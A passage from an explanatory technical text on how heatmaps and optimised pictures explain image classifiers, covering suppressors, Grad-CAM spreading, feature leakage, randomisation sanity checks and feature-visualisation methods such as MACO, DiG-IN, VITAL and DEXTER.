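$$x_1 = z + b, \qquad x_2 = b, \qquad S = x_1 - x_2 = z.$$

The score $S$ is perfect because subtracting the background removes the sunlight. The first pixel alone would not reliably distinguish birds from sunlight, since a bird in the shade ($z=1$, $b=0$) gives $x_1 = 1$, while an empty scene in bright sun ($z=0$, $b=3$) gives $x_1 = 3$.

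The gradient of the score is $(1, -1)$. A heatmap that shows the size of the gradient colours both pixels equally, although the background pixel alone carries no information about whether there is a bird. With $z=1$ and $b=3$ the pixels are 4 and 3, and gradient times input gives 4 and −3. Integrated gradients with a black baseline gives the same two numbers, since the formula is linear. They add up to the correct score of 1, so checking the total doesn't reveal a problem. A background of brightness 3 is just as common with a bird as without one, so the −3 is not evidence against a bird, though a reader would naturally take it that way.

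Occluding the background pixel by blacking it out raises the score from 1 to 4, which correctly shows that the classifier uses the pixel but doesn't show what it uses it for. A realistic change is more informative. If the sunlight drops from 3 to 1, both pixels get darker and the score remains 1. An analyst can also compare the classes without using the network. If the background is equally bright in photographs with and without birds, its brightness alone can't be evidence for a bird. Hummingbird feeders, however, are far more common in photographs of hummingbirds, so a feeder can be evidence for a hummingbird.

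Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, cite theoretical and experimental work from 2014 onwards in which popular heatmap methods systematically gave importance to suppressors. They also cite a finding that heatmaps that do this score better on the usual tests of faithfulness, since removing a suppressor makes the classifier perform worse. They think an input should count as important only if it has a statistical association with the class, which would exclude suppressors. That seems right for an auditor looking for spurious features, but someone who only wants to know which pixels affect the score can accept a heatmap that colours a suppressor. Mixing up the two questions is dangerous, because an engineer who "corrected" a classifier for using a suppressor would probably make it less accurate.

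### Conspicuous things

Clark and colleagues then tested a more damaging possibility, that heatmaps colour whatever stands out in a photograph, regardless of what the network learned. They took 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs and made three versions of the collection. The first had no watermarks. In the second, a pale, translucent logo appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it was evidence for "dog". In the third, the logo appeared on half of each, so it favoured neither class, though a network might still use it as a suppressor. For each version they trained 25 networks, using five random splits of the photographs and five random sets of starting weights.

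The networks trained on the second version did use the logo. Clark and colleagues measured the chance that a network scores a random dog as more dog-like than a random cat, where 0.5 is guessing. These networks got 0.92 on photographs with the same link between logo and dogs as in training, but 0.79 when the logo was equally common on both animals. Networks trained with the logo on half the photographs of each animal got about 0.89 on both sets. Heatmaps that show what a network has learned should look very different for these two groups of networks.

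The researchers then made heatmaps for each test photograph with and without the logo. They used deconvolution, integrated gradients, Gradient SHAP (a relative of integrated gradients that samples random points between the baseline and the photograph), and two versions of LRP. For each map they computed

$$\mathrm{RIW} = \frac{\text{average importance of a pixel in the logo area}}{\text{average importance of a pixel in the whole image}}.$$

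The ratio was around 1 without the logo and around 2 with it for all three groups of networks. The logo covers 1,983 of the 16,384 pixels, or 12%, so a ratio of 2 means it received about 24% of all the importance in the map. The ratio with the logo was highest for the networks that had never encountered a logo in training. If suppression had been the main cause, it should have been higher for the networks trained with the logo on half of each animal.

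| Method | Variation in RIW explained by the logo being in the photograph | Variation explained by whether the logo was linked to dogs or equally common on both |
|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 45% | 2% |
| Integrated gradients | 64% | 2% |
| Gradient SHAP | 63% | 2% |
| LRP, small constant added | 67% | 3% |
| LRP, positive and negative parts separate | 54% | 3% |
| Edge detector (no network) | 39% | None |
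| The photograph itself (no network) | 51% | None |

An edge detector is a fixed formula that marks sharp changes in brightness, and it behaved much like the heatmaps. Brightness also affected some of the heatmaps. Clark and colleagues repeated the experiment with the brightness values reversed, so that white was 0 and black was 1. The networks performed as well as before, but adding the logo now lowered the ratio for Gradient SHAP and the first kind of LRP, and mostly lowered it for integrated gradients. Deconvolution and the second kind of LRP still gave the logo more importance, which suggests that they respond mainly to its edges.

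These results weaken the heatmap evidence in the case of the copyright tag and the horses. Clark and colleagues point out that LRP might have coloured the tag whether or not the classifier had learned to use it. That probably doesn't fully explain why the tag was coloured, since the heatmaps for Lapuschkin and colleagues' deep network highlighted the horse and rider. The results don't affect the evidence from Lapuschkin and colleagues' edited photographs.

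The study used only one plain type of network, default settings and tasks with two classes, and it did not test Grad-CAM, occlusion or the plain gradient. The researchers took absolute values, which removes the distinction between evidence for and against a class. The logo's importance was slightly but consistently higher when it was linked to dogs, so the heatmaps did contain some information about what the networks had learned, but the difference was too small for anyone to find by looking at one heatmap.

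### Spreading

Grad-CAM can colour a region that has no effect on the answer. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau built a version of VGG-16 that could not use the bottom of the photograph. They fixed at zero every weight that connected the bottom nine rows of the last 14 by 14 activation maps to the rest of the network, so a strip 54 pixels high, or 24% of the image, had no influence on any logit. The network still put the right class among its top five answers for 87.0% of ImageNet test photographs, against 90.4% without the restriction.

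They tested it on images with two objects of the same class, one above the other, with the lower one in the unused strip. Grad-CAM coloured both. It gives each channel a single weight, the gradient averaged over the whole activation map, so it can't show that the network uses a channel in one place but not in another. Suppose a channel for dogs' heads has a value of 4 in both the top and bottom cells, with a gradient of 1 at the top and 0 at the bottom. The averaged weight is 0.5, so Grad-CAM gives each cell a value of 2. Multiplying the gradient by the activation separately in each cell gives the correct values, 4 at the top and 0 at the bottom.

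HiResCAM, a variant of Grad-CAM, does this. Taimeskhanov and colleagues scored the methods on a scale from 0 (the unused strip is dark) to 100 (all the colour is inside it). On one of their two sets of images, HiResCAM scored 0, Grad-CAM scored 22.7, and six other variants scored between 19.9 and 51.7. The second set gave similar figures.

This fault depends on the network's design. In ResNet-50 the last activation maps go through a plain average before the final sum, so the gradient is the same in every cell and averaging it loses nothing. Grad-CAM on the last layer of a ResNet therefore avoids this problem, but it is still subject to another kind of spreading. Nine rows of the activation map correspond to 144 pixels of the photograph, but the unused strip was only 54 pixels high. The cells just above the cut depend on pixels up to 90 pixels further down. A bright cell can therefore get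 its value from something well outside the square it covers on the heatmap.

An analyst can find the first problem with almost no extra effort by comparing Grad-CAM with HiResCAM. To find the second, the analyst has to cover the bright square, then its surroundings, and compare the effects.

### Leakage between photographs

A gradient map can also colour an area of an image because the evidence appears in that area in other images. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) showed this in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* with artificial images called BlockMNIST. Each image has two blocks, one above the other in random order. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other contains a square with diagonal lines, which is identical in both classes. The networks classified 99.99% of test images correctly, and blacking out the whole square changed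 almost none of their answers, so they evidently relied on the digit. Their gradient maps still coloured the digit and the square alike.

When Shah and colleagues moved the digit to the top block in every image and trained new networks, the gradient maps highlighted only the digit. The square and its lines looked the same as before, so their conspicuousness can't explain why the earlier maps had highlighted the square. That highlighting came from other training images, which had a digit in that position. Shah and colleagues call this feature leakage.

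A simple score shows how it can happen. Suppose the evidence, +1 or −1, appears in one of five positions and the other four are zero. The sum

$$S = x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + x_5$$

always has the right sign, and its gradient is 1 in all five positions, whichever one holds the evidence. The gradient gives the effect of putting evidence in a position, and that effect is the same in the empty ones. More flexible networks could avoid this, but Shah and colleagues proved that for one idealised kind of network, a solution that training can reach has equal gradients in every position where evidence ever appears, and none where it never appears. On photographs, leakage might colour an empty branch because hummingbirds sit on branches like it elsewhere in the training set.

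In this five-position example, gradient times input solves the problem because it gives zero for the empty positions. It might not solve it for the square in BlockMNIST, whose pixels aren't zero.

Shah and colleagues also looked for the problem in real photographs. They trained new networks on images that kept only the pixels with the largest gradients, or only those with the smallest. For standard ResNets on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, the pixels with the smallest gradients predicted the class better whenever the researchers kept less than 40% of the image. This is weaker evidence than BlockMNIST because the retrained networks may not use the same features as the originals. Robust classifiers did much better on both tests, and their gradient maps for BlockMNIST highlighted only the digit.

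### Object parts

A heatmap that highlights only the object can still leave unclear which feature the classifier used. If a heatmap for "husky" highlights the dog's face, the classifier could be responding to the fur, the shape of the eyes or the colouring. People tend to trust such heatmaps because they avoid the problems with backgrounds. A reader who recognises huskies by their eyes will probably conclude that the classifier does too, and will see nothing in the heatmap to suggest otherwise.

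The parts a heatmap highlights can depend on its settings. Kim and colleagues tried different cutoffs for their method on photographs of cabbage butterflies. With a cutoff between the 80th and 90th percentile, the maps coloured the butterfly and some of the flowers or grass around it. Above the 95th, they mainly coloured the spots on the wings. An analyst who saw only the second map would attribute the classification to the wing spots and not know that the flowers might also have mattered. The map also wouldn't show whether the colour, roundness or contrast of the spots mattered.

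Some features, such as the overall lightness of a photograph, have no specific location for a heatmap to highlight. In a second study, Clark and colleagues took 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles, then darkened half of the animal photographs and lightened half of the vehicle photographs. A network trained on these had a 97% chance of ranking a random pair correctly, but this fell to 64% on photographs where lightness was unrelated to the class, so the network had clearly learned to use lightness. A heatmap for such a network could still be brightest on the animal, and a reader would take that as a sign that the network was working as intended.

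Clark and colleagues stored the lightness of each pixel as a separate number so they could measure its importance directly, but this did not expose the fault. For four of the five methods, the importance of lightness rose and fell with the brightness of the test photograph and hardly depended on the network's training.

To find out which property of the part the classifier used, the analyst has to change one property and leave the others alone. Turning the husky's face grey removes the colour but keeps the shape. Blurring it removes the fine texture of the fur, and shuffling small tiles of it keeps the texture but breaks up the eyes. If only the blur lowers the husky logit, fur texture is a better guess than colour. None of these edits changes only one property perfectly, since shuffling, for example, also creates new edges. A result is therefore more convincing when two different edits support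 it.

### Maps that outline the object

Most photographs in a collection like ImageNet have one object, near the middle, with sharper edges than its surroundings. A method that only traces edges will outline the object, and the outline will look like a sensible explanation. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) found that an edge detector's output looked strikingly similar to some heatmaps, and warned of confirmation bias in people who read such outlines as explanations.

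They proposed two tests. The first replaces the network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the logits down, until no learned weights are left. A heatmap that depends on what the network learned should change a great deal along the way. The second trains a new network on photographs with shuffled labels. Such a network can memorise its training photographs but does no better than guessing on new ones, so its heatmaps shouldn't look like those of a network trained on the correct labels.

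The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero on the way back through the network, failed. Its maps barely changed when the researchers randomised Inception v3, an ImageNet network, even when every weight was random. The maps that multiply Grad-CAM by guided backpropagation also barely changed. The cat's stripes in the Grad-CAM paper appeared in a map of this combined kind, which adds to the doubt about them.

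With integrated gradients and gradient times input, a person could still make out the bird in the heatmap after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers. But the randomisation scrambled the signs of the pixel scores almost at once. The rank correlation with the original map fell to about zero when the researchers kept the signs, and stayed high when they took absolute values. Smilkov and colleagues had already observed that multiplying by the photograph, as both methods do, brings its edges into the heatmap.

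Adebayo and colleagues also worked out why a network with no training at all can act as an edge detector. They took a network with a single 3 by 3 filter whose outputs are set to zero if negative and then added up. Its gradient at pixel $(i,j)$ is

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{l=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+l}\;w_{kl},$$

where $w_{kl}$ are the filter's weights and $a$ is 1 where the output is positive and 0 elsewhere. In a smooth patch of sky, the values of $a$ are all the same, so every pixel has the same gradient. At the edge of a wing some are 1 and others 0, so the gradient there differs from its surroundings and the edge becomes visible, whatever the weights are. They suggest, without proving it, that something similar happens in deeper networks.

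Training can even make a network's heatmaps look right without much changing what the network relies on. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) pasted pictures of clothes onto photographic backgrounds and added a shortcut to each class, such as a coloured square, a typical background or a tint. They then penalised some networks for heatmaps that strayed from the clothes. This increased the share of importance on the clothes by up to 14 percentage points on average, but improved accuracy by at most 1.6 points on average when the shortcut no longer matched the class. Training the networks on images of the clothes with everything else removed improved that accuracy by up to 4.8 points.

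### Objections to the randomisation tests

The tests of Adebayo and colleagues became a standard hurdle for new methods, and other researchers have since found several faults in them.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the result of the sanity check depends on the images used. If an image contains only a digit, the heatmap should colour the digit, but a random network's heatmap may colour it too because there is nothing else there. Similar heatmaps are then weak evidence about the method. They made images by placing two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from the first of two groups. In this example, the trained network's heatmap should cover only the espresso. Guided backpropagation coloured only the espresso for the trained network and both objects for a random one,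 so it passed this test after failing the original. They don't dispute that a heatmap should depend on the network, but they conclude that the original test may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to the scoring. One measure in the original tests, structural similarity, compares two maps $A$ and $B$ patch by patch and includes the factor

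$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C},$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the two patches, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances and $C$ is a small constant. If both maps are random speckle, the covariance is about zero and so is the similarity. A method that ignored the network and printed random dots would pass with nearly the best possible score. That may be part of the reason why the speckled plain gradient did so well.

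They also show that randomising the top layers leaves much of the network intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the smooth surface of a lake, no later layer can respond to it either, whether its weights are learned or random, so a faithful heatmap should leave the lake dark before and after randomisation. In ResNet-34, which has connections that skip layers, the logits before and after randomising a layer were strongly correlated, so the heatmaps should be similar too. When the researchers tested methods by blurring parts of the photograph, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat the plain gradient and integrated gradients, the reverse of their order in the randomisation tests. Some of these researchers helped develop LRP and so have a stake in the matter, but anyone can check the argument about random dots.

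Passing the test is also weak evidence for a method, since it rules out only the crudest kind of error. Grad-CAM passed, but Taimeskhanov and colleagues then found that it coloured a strip that the network could not use. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) runs the layer-by-layer test on its own heatmaps, finds a low similarity and takes this as a sign that the coloured regions are what the model uses. That conclusion is too strong, because random dots would get a low similarity too. Failing the test is a good reason to distrust a method if the images contain several objects, but a weaker one if they contain a single object.

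### Checks, in order

The easiest check is to compare the heatmap with one made the same way from an untrained network of the same design, and with the output of an edge detector run on the photograph. Clark and colleagues used the Laplace filter, which replaces each pixel with the sum of its four neighbours minus four times its own value. This gives 0 in a uniform area, and where a dark area (0) meets a bright one (1), it gives 1 on the dark side of the edge and −1 on the bright side. If a feeder is equally bright in all three pictures, the heatmap is no evidence that the classifier relies on the feeder, although it still might. The analyst should keep positive and negative values distinct if the method produces both, and should try several sets of random weights, because one set can give an odd result.

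If the feeder stands out in the heatmap only with the trained network, the next step is to cover it or, better, replace it with something ordinary such as leaves. The control is to replace equally large areas elsewhere in the background. Suppose that replacing the feeder lowers the hummingbird logit by 2.0. If replacing the other areas lowers it by 0.3 on average, the feeder matters, but if replacing them also lowers it by about 2.0, the drop comes from the editing. A drop in the score still doesn't rule out a suppressor. When the heatmap highlights part of the object instead, the edit has to change one property at a time.

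Swapping the background tests everything around the object at once, including features that the heatmap missed. Dembinsky and colleagues ran a related test with two sets of images, one containing only the object and one containing only the shortcut, and took the difference

$$\Phi = A_{\text{object}} - A_{\text{shortcut}},$$

where $A$ is the classifier's accuracy on each set. A classifier that scores 80% on objects alone and 30% on shortcuts alone has a difference of +50 points, and a negative result means that the shortcut is the better guide to its answers. With real photographs, the cut edge around a pasted bird can itself disturb the classifier. The analyst can allow for this by pasting some hummingbirds onto backgrounds from other hummingbird photographs and some onto backgrounds from photographs of bees. Both sets have cut edges, so a difference in accuracy between them must come mostly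 from the backgrounds.

The analyst should repeat all of this on many images chosen at random, not for how good their heatmaps look. If a new background changes the classifier's answer for 12 of 100 photographs, the true rate is probably between about 6% and 18%, an estimate that can't be made from one striking example. The set should include photographs of other classes, to check whether the suspected feature is more common with hummingbirds than without them. A feature that is equally common in both may be a suppressor, and removing it could do more harm than good.

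## Making an optimised picture without noise

An optimised picture can show a feature that nobody thought to photograph, but the basic procedure produces a picture that looks like static. Every way of removing the static either hides part of what the classifier uses or adds something that does not come from the classifier. An analyst therefore has to know which parts of a clear picture come from the classifier and which from the method used to remove the static.

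### The basic procedure

The analyst first chooses what to maximise. Maximising a class logit gives a picture of the class as a whole. Maximising a single neuron gives a feature at one position in the image, while maximising a channel gives the same feature at many positions. *Feature Visualization* also describes maximising a whole layer, to find images that produce strong responses across all its channels. To audit the class "hummingbird", it makes sense to start by maximising its logit, and then maximise the units with the largest positive weights in it.

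The computer starts from a grey image or random pixels and repeats one step:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta\,\big(\nabla S(x_t) - \lambda \nabla R(x_t)\big).$$

Here $S$ is the chosen score, $\eta$ is the step size and $R$ is a penalty on unnatural images, weighted by $\lambda$. Suppose the penalty is the square of the pixel value, $\lambda$ is 1 and $\eta$ is 0.1. If a pixel has value 0.2 and the score's gradient there is 0.5, the penalty's gradient is 2 × 0.2 = 0.4, so the pixel rises by 0.1 × (0.5 − 0.4) = 0.01. If the score's gradient stays at 0.5, the pixel stops changing at 0.25, where the two gradients cancel. The pictures in *Feature Visualization* took 2,560 such steps.

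### Why the result looks like static

Any image is a sum of waves of light and dark, some coarse (a few broad bands across the image) and some fine (changing from one pixel to the next). Most possible waves are fine. Only one in 64 has a frequency below an eighth of the maximum both across and down the image. A single fine wave usually has little effect on the score, but the procedure can strengthen thousands at once, and their effects add up.

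*Feature Visualization* reports that nobody fully understands why these patterns form, but that the network's design seems to play an important part. Many networks shrink the image by moving a filter two pixels at a time. If the filter is three pixels wide, every second pixel falls under two filter positions and the others fall under one. The gradient therefore tends to be larger at the pixels that fall under two positions, which produces a checkerboard. A long enough run usually brings out some of what the unit detects in photographs, but the fine patterns dominate the picture.

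### How a penalty makes a picture clear

A small example shows what happens when a method removes the noise. Suppose a classifier's score depends on one coarse pattern, with weight 3, and 100 fine patterns, with weight 0.5 each. Let $a$ be the strength of the coarse pattern in the picture and $b_i$ the strength of fine pattern $i$. The procedure maximises

$$3a + 0.5\sum_{i=1}^{100} b_i \;-\; \tfrac12\Big(a^2 + c\sum_{i=1}^{100} b_i^2\Big),$$

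where $c$ is the extra penalty on fine patterns. The maximum is at $a = 3$ and $b_i = 0.5/c$.

With an equal penalty ($c=1$), each pattern's strength equals its weight. A pattern's energy is its squared strength, so the coarse pattern has an energy of 9 and the 100 fine patterns together have 100 × 0.25 = 25. The fine patterns therefore account for 25/34, or about 74%, of the picture's energy, and a viewer would see mostly static.

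With ten times the penalty on fine patterns ($c=10$), each one has a strength of only 0.05. Together they account for 0.25 of the total energy of 9.25, or about 3%, and the coarse pattern stands out clearly. The classifier's weights have not changed, so the picture is clearer only because the penalty hides most of the fine patterns' contribution.

The score falls from 34 to 11.5 in the clear picture. The fine patterns still contribute 2.5 of those 11.5 points (22%), although they are almost invisible. Photographs rarely contain such fine patterns at full strength, so the clear picture may be a better guide to how the classifier handles ordinary photographs, but it doesn't show the full range of features the classifier responds to.

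### Smoothness penalties

A common penalty, total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels:

$$R(x) = \sum_{i,j} (x_{i+1,j}-x_{i,j})^2 + (x_{i,j+1}-x_{i,j})^2 .$$

A row of pixels with the values 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 has a penalty of 4, while the row 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 has a penalty of 1. The formula penalises static and the barbs of a feather alike, so it weakens both.

Blurring the picture slightly after every step has a similar effect. *Feature Visualization* points out that this amounts to a squared penalty that depends on frequency, as in the example. Suppose each blur removes 1% of a coarse pattern and 10% of a fine one. A pattern with weight $w$ gains $\eta w$ at each step and stops growing when the blur removes as much as the step adds, at a strength of $99\eta w$ for the coarse pattern and $9\eta w$ for the fine one. For the same weight, the fine pattern ends up eleven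 times weaker, much as it would with the tenfold penalty. A bilateral filter, which blurs smooth areas but preserves edges, does somewhat less damage.

The method assumes that smooth images are more likely, and the classifier determines which smooth patterns appear. If a picture of a husky has no fur texture, the classifier may still rely on fur, because the smoothness penalty would remove most of the texture even if it did.

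### Random shifts

Another way to suppress noise is to move the picture slightly before each step, so that the procedure maximises the average score over many small movements. *Feature Visualization* shifted its pictures by up to 16 pixels, changed their size by up to 5%, rotated them by up to 5 degrees and shifted them again by up to 8 pixels. It reports that even small movements work very well, especially when combined with a penalty on fine patterns.

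When stripes alternate every pixel, a shift of one pixel swaps light and dark. If the original stripes raise the score by 1 and the swapped stripes lower it by 1, their average effect on the score is zero, so the procedure doesn't add them. A wing 60 pixels wide looks almost the same after the shift, so it stays in the picture.

With shifts, what appears in the picture depends more on the classifier than it does with a smoothness penalty, because a fine texture can survive if the classifier responds to it wherever it falls. The method assumes only that a feature worth showing doesn't depend on its exact position, size or angle. That assumption might still hide something important, such as the blue padding at the image borders that the aeroplane classifier relied on. The procedure in *Feature Visualization* adds its own padding and then crops it off to avoid artefacts at the edges.

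### Fourier parameterisation

*Feature Visualization* also changes the quantities that the computer adjusts. Instead of adjusting pixels, it adjusts the strengths of the waves that make up the image, using a calculation called the Fourier transform:

$$x = \mathcal{F}^{-1}(z \odot w).$$

The list $z$ holds an adjustable number for each wave, $w$ holds fixed scaling factors that are larger for coarse waves, and $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ adds the waves up into an image. Each step therefore changes coarse waves more than fine ones. The method similarly adjusts colour through combinations of red, green and blue that vary independently in the training set, because the three colours tend to rise and fall together in photographs.

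This changes how fast the procedure moves in each direction but not which picture is best, so strictly speaking it isn't a penalty. In the example, suppose both kinds of pattern have the equal penalty, but each step takes a coarse pattern 10% of the remaining way to its final strength and a fine pattern only 1%. The fine patterns then account for about 6% of the energy after 10 steps, 53% after 100 and 73% after 500. The picture is clear early on only because the fine patterns are still much further from their final strength, so the number of steps is as much a part of the method as any penalty.

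Real networks are more complicated because their scores have many separate peaks, and the starting direction influences which one the procedure reaches. *Feature Visualization* doesn't establish whether its method only speeds up the search or also leads to different pictures. The pictures were still improving when the runs ended, which suggests that it only speeds up the search, but the method did seem to reduce fine patterns when all other remedies were turned off. The classifier still determines the content of the picture, but the method favours coarse waves and typical colour combinations.

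### Fixing the strength of every wave

These techniques work less well on newer networks. Fel and colleagues averaged the frequencies in Fourier pictures of 1,000 classes for a vision transformer, and found that the fine waves had far more energy than they do in photographs. They didn't find this with older networks such as VGG. Adding more random movements didn't solve the problem.

Their method, MACO, prevents the procedure from changing the strength of any wave. Each wave has a magnitude $r$ (how strong it is) and a phase $\varphi$ (where its light and dark bands fall). MACO sets every magnitude to its average over a collection of natural photographs such as ImageNet and optimises only the phases:

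$$\varphi^* = \arg\max_{\varphi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[S\big(\tau(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi}))\big)\Big],$$

where $\tau$ is a random crop with some added noise. Fel and colleagues chose phase because experiments on human vision show that people recognise objects mainly by phase. If a classifier responds to an edge, the procedure can line up many waves so that their bands meet at one place and form that edge.

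MACO sets the strength of every wave, and the classifier determines only how the waves line up. In the weight-3 example, if fine patterns make up 3% of the energy in photographs, MACO would give them 3% of the energy in the picture, both for the original classifier and for one that ignored them completely. The amount of fine detail in the picture is therefore no evidence of how much the classifier uses it. A wire fence would also be difficult to draw with average magnitudes, because its regular mesh puts unusually high energy into a few waves.

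Fel and colleagues measured how much this realism lowers the class score (logit) on FlexiViT, a vision transformer. The full method reached a logit of 5.12. They then removed, in turn, a final step that fades out unimportant areas, the random crops and the added noise. With all three removed, the logit rose to 11.7, but the pictures became less like real photographs of their class. Fel and colleagues also acknowledge that showing a spurious feature may require a picture whose frequencies differ from those of natural images.

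### Image generators and diffusion models

A stronger prior is a generator, a second network that turns a list of numbers $z$ into a realistic image $G(z)$. The procedure adjusts $z$ instead of the pixels to maximise $S(G(z))$. The picture can contain only what the generator can produce, so most of the static disappears.

*Feature Visualization* places priors on a scale that runs from no prior at all to searching through real photographs. Stronger priors make the pictures more realistic but also more likely to include things that merely accompany the feature. Suppose a classifier recognises hummingbirds by a red throat alone. A generator trained on photographs has learned to draw red throats with beaks, wings and often a feeder, so it may add these to the picture even though the classifier uses only the throat.

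Diffusion models are the strongest generators in this line of work. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step until an image emerges, usually following a text prompt. Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023), in *DiG-IN*, used one called Stable Diffusion, with a version of the procedure in which all the randomness is in the starting noise. The finished image is then a fixed function of that noise and the text inputs, so a computer can pass the classifier's gradient back through the whole process:

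$$\max_{z_T,\,(C_t),\,(\varnothing_t)} \;\phi_n\big(x(z_T, (C_t), (\varnothing_t))\big).$$

Here $z_T$ is the starting noise, $C_t$ is the adjustable encoding of the prompt at step $t$, $\varnothing_t$ is the encoding of an empty prompt, and $\phi_n$ is the value of the chosen unit. The method needs no retraining and works with any classifier that has gradients.

Their best demonstration uses four neurons in the second-to-last layer of an ImageNet classifier, all of which respond to some kind of water. The optimised pictures show a different kind of water for each neuron. More importantly, the picture for one neuron doesn't strongly activate the other three. Stable Diffusion supplied the realistic waves and lighting, but the measured activations come from the classifier, so the differences between the neurons are probably real.

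The classifier only partly determines the subject of each picture. Augustin and colleagues first had another model list the objects in the training photographs that most activated a neuron. They generated images of each object and started the optimisation from the object whose images activated the neuron most on average. If all those photographs showed a dog by a lake, the optimisation might start with a dog even though the neuron responds only to the water. The optimisation can correct this, but a viewer can't assume that it did.

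The method can also search for images on which two classifiers disagree. Augustin and colleagues compared an ordinary ImageNet classifier with CLIP, a network that labels an image by matching it to a written class name. They found that CLIP labelled waffles as "waffle iron" and a spoon on a wooden table as "wooden spoon". Real photographs from the web produced the same errors, so the result doesn't depend on Stable Diffusion's influence on the generated pictures.

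### Matching the activations of real photographs

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) adjusts a new image until its activations in several layers of the network are distributed like those of real photographs, instead of maximising the score. For a class, it uses 50 random training photographs. For an inner unit, it uses 50 small patches from the photographs that activate the unit most.

The comparison ignores where in the image a value occurs. Suppose a channel has the values 5, 1, 9 and 3 at four positions in the new image, and its average sorted values in the photographs are 0, 0, 2 and 6. The largest value, 9, has a target of 6, the next largest, 5, has a target of 2, and the other two have targets of 0. The penalty is the average squared difference:

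$$\frac{(9-6)^2 + (5-2)^2 + (3-0)^2 + (1-0)^2}{4} = 7 .$$

This discourages the repetition common in other optimised pictures. An image containing fifty beaks has far too many high values in the beak channel compared with photographs of one bird.

ResNet-50, the network used to make the pictures, assigned 99.9% of the VITAL pictures to the intended class, but only 29.4% of the MACO pictures. For one MACO picture meant to show a Maltese dog, its top two classes were "silky terrier" and "coral reef". Although the networks and settings differed, MACO's low score is hard to reconcile with the results of Fel and colleagues, who found that six other classifiers correctly identified 82% to 97% of the pictures that MACO made from a related network.

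However, a high success rate is not surprising when the method copies the activations of real photographs of the class. The photographs determine how much of each feature should appear, even though the channels come from the classifier. If many of the hummingbird photographs contain a feeder, the picture may show one even if the feeder has no effect on the logit.

Görgün and colleagues address this by multiplying each activation by its relevance to the chosen unit or class, which they calculate with LRP. For "agaric", a type of mushroom, the ordinary picture shows the mushroom with its stem, while the weighted picture concentrates on the cap and the colour of its spores. They describe a trade-off between making a picture easy to understand and making it faithful to the network's reasoning. The weighted picture is better for an audit, although it depends on LRP calculating relevance correctly.

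A class picture takes about 40 seconds, compared with 23 to 28 seconds for MACO, and a picture of an inner unit takes two to three minutes. The method still handles complex scenes poorly and loses local detail, which gave its pictures of a Persian cat and a husky an unrealistic structure. For one vision transformer, the method's pictures of scorpions and water snakes didn't clearly show the animals.

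### Optimising a text prompt

*DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi et al., 2025) optimises words instead of an image. A language model, BERT, fills in the blanks of a sentence such as "a picture of a ___ with ___", and Stable Diffusion draws the result. The classifier scores the drawing, and its gradient passes back through Stable Diffusion to a list of numbers that influences BERT's choice of words. The procedure also keeps track of the words that have worked best so far, because the gradient is too weak on its own after passing back that far. The method produces both pictures and a readable prompt.

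The classifier influences only the choice of words here. Stable Diffusion turns those words into a picture, and it can already produce pictures of most ImageNet classes. Carnemolla and colleagues tested how much the optimised words add. For each of 30 classes, they generated 100 images and counted how many activated the class. Half the classes had annotations for core features and half for spurious ones.

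| Prompt | Average for classes with core features | Average for classes with spurious features |
|---|---|---|
| Class name only | 86.40 | 43.06 |
| Description written by ChatGPT | 78.53 | 41.20 |
| DEXTER's optimised words | 87.86 | 63.00 |

For the core features, the class name alone did almost as well as ten minutes of optimisation. The 20-point gain for spurious features is more interesting, because a class name doesn't describe the surroundings that a classifier may have learned to use. The results varied widely from class to class, with standard deviations above 30 points for the spurious features, so the average is a weak predictor of the result for any particular class.

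Carnemolla and colleagues call the method data-free because it doesn't use the classifier's training photographs. But BERT and Stable Diffusion were both trained on enormous collections of their own, and what they learned can affect the result. To test for this, the researchers started the search with a misleading word, such as "lion" for the class "tiger". They report that the search still found features of the right class. This rules out one crude kind of error, but it doesn't show that every detail in a picture comes from the classifier.

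### Sampling many images

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, object to both penalties and prompts. A penalty, they argue, is a hidden claim about what images are like. The image that maximises $S(x) - \lambda R(x)$ is also the most probable image under

$$\pi(x) \propto e^{S(x)}\,e^{-\lambda R(x)},$$

and the second factor acts as a prior. In the weight-3 example, the tenfold penalty amounts to a claim that the strengths of fine patterns have a tenth of the variance of the coarse one. An analyst could check such a claim against photographs, but people who choose a penalty because the result looks good rarely do.

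They also object to showing only the most probable image, which may be quite unlike a typical one. With the equal penalty and no classifier, the most probable picture in the example is blank, with an energy of 0. Pictures drawn at random from the same prior have an average energy of 101, one unit for each pattern.

They object to prompts because words lose information. A network may have a feature for a particular curve or texture that no phrase describes. A method that can only change the prompt has to use the closest description available, and the picture may then show what that describes instead of the feature. They support this objection with a proof that limiting the search to prompts generally forces the images further from natural photographs for the same average activation. The objection probably applies less to *DiG-IN*, which also changes the starting noise. It also matters less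 for class logits, since most classes have names.

Zhou and colleagues propose drawing several images from

$$q(x) \propto p(x)\,e^{\beta s(x)},$$

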